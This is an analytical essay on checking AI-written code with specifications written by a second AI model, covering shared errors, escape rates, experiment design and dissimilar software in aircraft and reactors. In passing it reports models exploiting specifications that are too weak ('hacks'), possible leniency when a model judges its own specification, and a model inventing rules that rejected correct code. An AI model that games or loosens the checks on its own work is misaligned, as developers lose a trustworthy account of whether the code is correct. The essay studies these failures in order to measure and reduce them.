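The 2025 studies measure the more relevant quantity for specifications, because a shared error requires matching mistakes, but the programming study uses the more relevant task. Even if both trends hold, better models won't necessarily make the check worse. For example, if better models reduce the chance that the second author is also wrong from 50% to 35%, while the share of matching mistakes rises from 52% to 74%, then *c*, the product of the two, stays at about 0.26. A wrong program would be as likely to pass as before, but less wrong code would get through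 overall because the better programmer writes less of it.

### Models that prove their own specifications

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, come closest to changing only the author of a specification. Six models wrote specifications for 164 short Python tasks in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the researchers wrote their own specification for each task. A model then had to prove, test case by test case, that a specification accepted the correct output. For a specification to count, the model had to succeed on every test case, of which there were about 756 per task:

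| Model | Own specifications, own proofs | Own specifications, proofs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Human specifications, model's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 18 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 46 | 46 | 50 |

Gemini proved at least as many of each model's specifications as that model did itself, which Yang and colleagues describe as limited self-verification bias. The result mainly reflects skill at proving, because Rocq checks every proof and a model cannot pass its own specification by being lenient. It also doesn't show what happens when one model writes both the specification and the code, because the reference code came with the tasks and every specification writer saw it.

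Leniency could have affected a later stage, in which a model judged whether the specification accepted each of ten wrong outputs per task. The model had to supply a proof only when it judged that the specification accepted an output, so nobody would have noticed if it wrongly judged that the specification rejected one. But only Gemini judged the outputs, so the experiment cannot compare models judging their own specifications with models judging another model's.

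All 107 specifications that reached this stage passed it. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications for simple tasks are usually precise once they accept all the right outputs. But ten wrong outputs from slightly altered programs are a mild test, and the hacks in Agarwal and colleagues' study exposed many specifications that accepted too much.

The models proved 12.9% of tasks on average with human specifications, compared with 7.8% with their own. This difference is probably weak evidence about independence, because many of the models' specifications were not valid Rocq, including 151 of DeepSeek's 164. Gemini, which made the fewest such mistakes, proved nearly as many of its own specifications as of the human ones.

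### Comparing several translations of one requirement

A developer can also have models translate the same requirement into logic several times and use a solver to check whether the results are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes taking many translations from one model and discarding those that fail an automatic comparison with the original sentence. It treats ambiguity as a separate problem. Filtering can remove chance mistranslations, but if a sentence has two meanings, two contradictory translations can both be faithful.

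Using two models does not guarantee a correct translation. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, combined independent translations by two models with several rounds of auditing and review by human experts. The paper still warns that "shared misinterpretations" may remain.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the second model with a fixed linguistic analysis. A program works out which logical forms a sentence's grammar allows, and a solver checks whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them. If the program cannot handle the sentence or the solver reaches no conclusion, the system gives no verdict. The check should share few of a language model's tendencies. It could catch a translation that confuses "every customer who has a voucher" with "some customer who has a voucher", but it cannot determine from grammar whether the shop deducts the voucher before deciding on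 free postage.

### People, standards and recorded data

A person doesn't learn to program from the same collection of text as an AI model, and people's answers also seem to vary more. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's did. It is unclear whether this holds for specifications, which leave less room for variety. After all, the students in the Knight–Leveson experiment often failed on the same inputs.

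How well the specification's writer knows the shop may matter more than whether the writer is human. A freelance programmer who has only the written requirement must guess what "spend" means, while the employee who answers complaints about postage probably knows. Similarly, an AI model with access to the shop's terms and conditions may write a better specification than a person without them.

A published standard can settle such questions, for example how to round a tax amount, for many developers at once. But the standard still has to be turned into a specification, and an AI model doing this may misread the standard just as another model misread the requirement.

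Recorded data need less interpretation. If the shop has last year's orders, with the vouchers used and the postage charged, a developer can run the new code on them and compare the results. An order for 55 euros with a 10-euro voucher and 5 euros postage shows which reading the shop has been using. The old software may have been wrong, though, or the shop may have changed its policy. The records also don't cover cases that have never come up, such as a voucher worth more than the order.

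### What a second model is worth

A second model costs little to use and can catch mistakes and habits that the first would repeat. The evidence favours one that is at least as capable as the first. In Song's experiment, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Claude reviewing its own work, and GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a strong reviewer. If two models of similar quality are available, it is sensible to use one from a different developer, since this removes one more shared cause of errors.

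A second model also introduces its own misunderstandings. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other companies' models to the reviewing model's assumptions. In most of these, the model reported that a tool or feature did not exist. A model with the same gap in its knowledge could write a specification that makes the verifier reject correct code.

A second model may remove the less important mistakes and leave the ones that matter. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, for example, programs by different agents contained the same mistake about circles. If the specification writer had also made it, the proof would have succeeded even though the programs were wrong.

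More complete specifications may help almost as much as a different author. Suppose, as before, that 10% of programs are wrong, 20% of specifications are too weak to catch the fault, and *c* is 0.40. About 5.5% of the accepted programs are then wrong. If a second developer's model lowers *c* to 0.30, the share falls to 4.7%. Keeping the original model but halving the number of weak specifications would lower the share from 5.5% to 4.9%. These inputs are assumptions, but they show why a developer should not put all their effort into finding a different author.

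Disagreement is useful even when neither author is reliable, because it gives the developer a specific question to ask the shop. Suppose 60% of models misread the voucher rule in the same way. If the programmer has made this mistake, a second model chosen at random has a 40% chance of disagreeing, and there is a 78% chance that at least one of three further models will disagree. If 95% misread it, the chance with three is only 14%. In that case, asking the shop about vouchers is a better use of time than asking a fourth model.

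## Measuring how independent a specification is of the code

A team that builds software with AI models can measure, on its own work, how often a specification accepts wrong code that the specification's author has not seen. The 2026 studies did not measure this. The team needs a collection of wrong programs, specifications from each author it is considering, and a verifier.

### Collecting the programs and the specifications

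The wrong programs should come from the model that writes the team's code and should have passed the team's ordinary tests. A program that fails those tests would never reach the verifier, so including it would make the specifications seem more useful than they are.

Finding enough wrong programs can be difficult. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) gave a coding agent 20 tasks from two public benchmarks. The agent solved 19, which left too few faults to compare anything. If a model gets 5% of its programs wrong, finding 300 wrong ones requires about 6,000 programs. Harder tasks produce a higher rate of faults, but perhaps not the same kinds that occur in everyday work.

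The team must then confirm that each program is wrong, using a source that neither the code's author nor the specification's author supplied. For the web shop, this could be last year's orders or the employee who handles complaints about postage. Nogueira and colleagues took the correct outputs from human-written programs and generated the test inputs with a model outside the comparison. Even a trusted source can be wrong. Bishop reports that when researchers reran the tests of the reactor programs from England, Norway and Finland, they found a common fault, caused by an incorrect acceptance test, in versions they had considered perfect.

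Each candidate author then writes a specification from the requirement and the function's name, inputs and output type. Sion and April recommend the same separation for tests. In their scheme, the checker sees the interface but not the code, and nobody may change the checks once the checker has seen the code. Any loop invariants can wait until the precondition and postcondition are final.

The team should decide beforehand what to do with attempts that fail for technical reasons. In Song's review experiment, 14 of the 540 sessions with other companies' models crashed or produced unreadable output. Song first scored them as reviews that found nothing and later excluded them, and one pattern in the results depended on this choice. Specifications with syntax errors raise the same problem. A team that would normally ask the model to try again should do so in the experiment too.

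Finally, the verifier checks every wrong program against every author's specification for it, which gives an escape rate for each author.

### Why correct programs have to be included

A specification that no program can satisfy has an escape rate of zero because it rejects every program, so the team also has to run correct programs and count how many the verifier rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a postcondition that is always true gets a perfect score on this second measure, since it never rejects a correct result.

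*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports what share of 30 faulty and 18 correct programs AI-written tests rejected. When the models worked from a specification, GPT-4o-mini's tests rejected 93% of the faulty programs and 67% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.5's rejected all of the faulty programs and none of the correct ones. In the other setup, GPT-4o-mini's tests rejected 73% of the faulty programs and 89% of the correct ones, so a rejection was, if anything, evidence that the program was correct.

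Some false alarms come from rules that a model makes up. When the researchers had a model derive the specification and pressed it to cover unusual cases, the tests caught every faulty program but rejected a third of the correct ones. For example, the model's specification for a function that reads Roman numerals allowed only capitals, so a test required the function to reject "iv", which the reference program accepts.

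### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team collects 300 wrong programs written by model A, each for a different requirement. A fresh instance of model A and another company's model B each write a specification for every requirement. The verifier accepts 90 of the wrong programs against A's specifications and 60 against B's, so the escape rates are 30% and 20%.

An approximate 95% interval for an escape rate *e* measured on *n* programs is

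*e* ± 1.96 √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

This gives 24.8% to 35.2% for A and 15.5% to 24.5% for B. But both authors faced the same 300 programs, so the team can compare them program by program:

| | B's specification accepts | B's specification rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A's specification accepts | 45 | 45 |
| A's specification rejects | 15 | 195 |

Only the 60 programs on which the authors differ can show which author is better. A's specification let the wrong program through in 45 of these cases, and B's did in 15. If the authors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 7,000 experiments. The difference between the escape rates is 10 percentage points, with an interval of 5 to 15. Ignoring the pairing would have widened the interval to 3 to 17.

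These intervals are too narrow if several programs come from one requirement, because an author who misreads it will probably accept all of them. Wang and colleagues, for example, used up to two wrong programs per problem. In the worst case, if the 300 programs came from 100 requirements and the three for each requirement were always accepted or rejected together, the interval for the difference would widen to run from 1 to 19 points. Song avoided this problem by averaging the repeated reviews of each text and then comparing reviewers across the 30 texts.

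Suppose the team also has 300 correct programs, and the verifier accepts 240 of them with A's specifications but only 160 with B's. With either author's specifications, a correct program is then 2.7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. B's lower escape rate is no advantage, because B's specifications reject more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. If the verifier had accepted 240 correct programs with B's specifications too, the ratio for B would have been 4, and a successful proof with B's specifications would have been better evidence of correctness than one with A's.

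An author whose specifications accept none of the 300 wrong programs may still have a nonzero escape rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no escapes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 wrong programs without an escape.

### Separating weak specifications from shared errors

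A lower escape rate may mean only that B writes more complete specifications, not that B is more independent of A's code. To distinguish the two, the team checks whether each specification that accepted a wrong program also allows the correct output. Specifications that do are counted as weak, as are those whose preconditions exclude the failing input.

Here are two ways in which the inspection could turn out, again with invented numbers:

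| | Model A | Model B, if it shares fewer errors | Model B, if it is more complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak specifications | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| Shared errors | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Shared errors among specifications that are not weak | 16% | 6% | 14% |

The last row is *c* from the formula for the escape rate. In the middle column, changing the author removed most of the shared errors. In the right-hand column, B repeats A's mistakes almost as often as A does, so the team might have gained as much by asking A for more complete specifications.

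People should do this sorting by hand, preferably without knowing who wrote each specification. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic classification with their own reading of 150 specifications. Agreement was between 0.51 and 0.57, depending on the model, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is adequate for a rough count but not for distinguishing the two versions of model B in the table.

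### Inserted faults and natural ones

Since wrong programs are scarce, researchers often insert faults into correct ones. *Spec-Harness* alters the outputs instead, making up to five wrong values from each correct one. Creating faults artificially takes little effort and is good at exposing weak specifications, but these faults do not come from misreading the requirement.

Suppose that model A misreads the voucher rule in both the code and the specification. A researcher tests the specification by taking a correct program and changing "50 or more" to "more than 50", or changing a result from 5 euros to 6. The specification catches both changes and gets a perfect score, but it accepts the program that A writes with the misread rule.

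Sion and April inserted 46 faults into three services and compared the tests of the agent that had built each service with those of a separate checker. Their main result was that a checker working in a fresh conversation caught significantly more faults than the builder's own tests, but a checker from another provider did no better than a fresh instance. The builder's programs were correct before the faults were inserted, so there were hardly any misreadings for another provider's model to avoid. The experiment is good evidence that a fresh look finds cases the builder forgot to test, but it provides little evidence about whether a second model would repeat the builder's misunderstandings.

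Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, compared natural and deliberate faults. They asked GPT-3.5 for 200 solutions to each of 164 Python problems and kept the wrong ones as natural faults. They also asked for 200 more with a deliberate error. GPT-4's postconditions caught 81% of the natural faults on average, against 85% of all faults. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 62% and 72%. Postconditions that checked the type of the result caught only 14% of the natural faults, but 27% of all faults. The gap between natural and deliberate faults must be wider than these figures show, because the figures for all faults include the natural ones.

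But this gap probably has little to do with shared errors. Endres and colleagues scored only postconditions that accepted the reference program's output on every test. A postcondition with a shared error forbids the correct output, so they would have discarded it if a test covered the case. Their result suggests that natural faults are subtler than inserted ones and that weak specifications are less likely to catch them. Testing with inserted faults therefore makes specifications look stronger than they are, and it also misses shared errors. Newer models would score higher than the ones tested, but there is no obvious reason why the direction of the gap should have changed.

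A team can still use inserted faults to reject weak specifications before comparing authors on its few natural faults. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) counts a set of postconditions as complete if it catches every inserted fault, but describes this measure as a proxy rather than a definitive test.

### When some requirements are hard for everyone

In the worked example, 45 of the 300 wrong programs passed under both authors' specifications. If the two specifications had let programs through independently, the expected number would have been 30% of 20% of 300, or 18. The excess does not by itself show that the two models reason similarly.

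But suppose that 180 of the programs came from clear requirements, where neither author's specifications accepted a wrong program, and 120 from hard ones such as the voucher rule. On the hard ones, A's specifications accepted 90 of 120 (75%) and B's accepted 60 (50%). If these acceptances were independent within the hard group, both authors' specifications would accept 75% of 50% of 120, which is exactly 45, so two authors with nothing in common would have produced the same result. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect with their difficulty function.

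One remedy is to group the requirements by difficulty and compare the two authors within each group. The measure of difficulty must not come from those two authors, or the grouping will hide the correlation the team wants to find. It could be the share of other people or models who misread the requirement. Nogueira and colleagues did something similar when they separated ordinary tests from edge cases, because their pairwise *Z* assumes that all tests are equally hard. They acknowledge that difficulty may still vary within each category, so an excess that remains after grouping may be due to difficulty. If the excess disappears, as it does here, the team need not assume that the two models have anything special in common.

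Another remedy is to compare the pair with unrelated authors. Tieman and Markou did this for exam questions. If two models answer wrongly at rates *p* and *r*, and two wrong answers by other models match with probability *h*, the expected share of matching mistakes is

*pr* / (*p* + *r* − *pr*) × *h*.

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. With *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.5, the expected share is about 7%, and only matches beyond that suggest that the two models are alike. For specifications, the team could ask several other models to specify the same requirements and use their average escape rate as the standard. If those specifications let through an average of 20% of A's wrong programs and A's own specification lets through 30%, A may be repeating its programming mistakes in its specification.

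A may also just be bad at writing specifications. Song had the same difficulty with reviewers, since changing the model changes its ability along with its independence. The team can separate the two by collecting wrong programs from B as well. These are invented escape rates for the two explanations:

| Wrong programs | With A's specifications | With B's specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 30% | 20% |
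| Written by B, if B is simply the better specifier | 30% | 20% |
| Written by B, if each model repeats its own mistakes | 20% | 30% |

If model B writes better specifications, the team should use them regardless of which model writes the code. If each model makes the same mistakes in its specifications as in its code, the team should have one model write the code and the other write the specification.

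Such a comparison applies only to the two models tested, not to models from different companies in general. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs but only 38 models. They calculated their intervals by resampling models, because pairs that share a model are not independent evidence.

Neither remedy can reveal a mistake that nearly all models make. If every model misreads the voucher rule because of something in the public training data, the rule will look like a difficult requirement. Including people among the unrelated authors could expose the mistake, unless they misread the rule too. Adjusting for difficulty also does not make the check any safer. In the example, 15% of the wrong programs pass under both specifications whatever the reason, although the team would get only 6% by multiplying the two escape rates.

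### Failure rates too low to measure

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1991) explain why multiplying failure probabilities does not work when the required failure rate is too low to measure, which is when multiplying is most tempting. They had in mind systems whose probability of failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a flight of one to ten hours.

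A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Extrapolating from how a program improves as developers remove its faults does not help either. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if each program handled only one input a minute in service and testing ran a thousand times faster than that, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 19 and 66 years.

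The calculated failure probability of a voting system depends heavily on whether its versions are assumed to fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, a rate that testing can establish, and the system handles one input per second. If the versions fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that, without this assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

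The developer would therefore have to show that the versions are independent. But the vote fails whenever any two versions fail together, so no pair can fail together more often than the system is allowed to fail. Measuring joint failures that rare takes as long as testing the whole system, which the developer wanted to avoid.

A long test without coincident failures can even be misleading. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing no coincident failure. A developer who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

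Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can show that independence fails when failure rates are high enough to observe, but they cannot show that it holds at much lower rates. In Butler and Finelli's words, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". A more elaborate model of coincident failures would not solve this problem, because nobody could check the model at the rates that matter. Butler and Finelli saw two options, both unappealing. One was to accept a less demanding target, and the other was to stop trying to demonstrate by experiment that the target had been met.

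Their argument is about measurement. It does not show that separate versions are useless or rule out proof, although the same limit applies to the specification's escape rate. A team that uses two specifications has to count how often both accept the same wrong program instead of multiplying their escape rates.

### Dissimilar software in aircraft and reactors

Safety standards set rules for who does the checking. Sion and April cite DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that requires more verification and independence for higher software levels, and IEEE 1012, which distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers. These rules can stop programmers from approving their own work, but Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to derive a probability from that separation.

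Engineers have used dissimilar software, as in the Airbus A320, without multiplying the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together. Bishop describes how Airbus pairs two different computers, one monitoring the other. If they disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. In Canada's CANDU reactors, two different computer systems each trigger their own shutdown mechanism, so there is no vote.

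Bishop suggests that protective systems that do different jobs may make more sense than several versions of one program, because every version is wrong if the requirement is wrong. The web shop could do something similar by comparing its postage income with the courier's bills every month. An unexplained shortfall might show that too many customers are getting free postage, even if the code and the specification both allow it.
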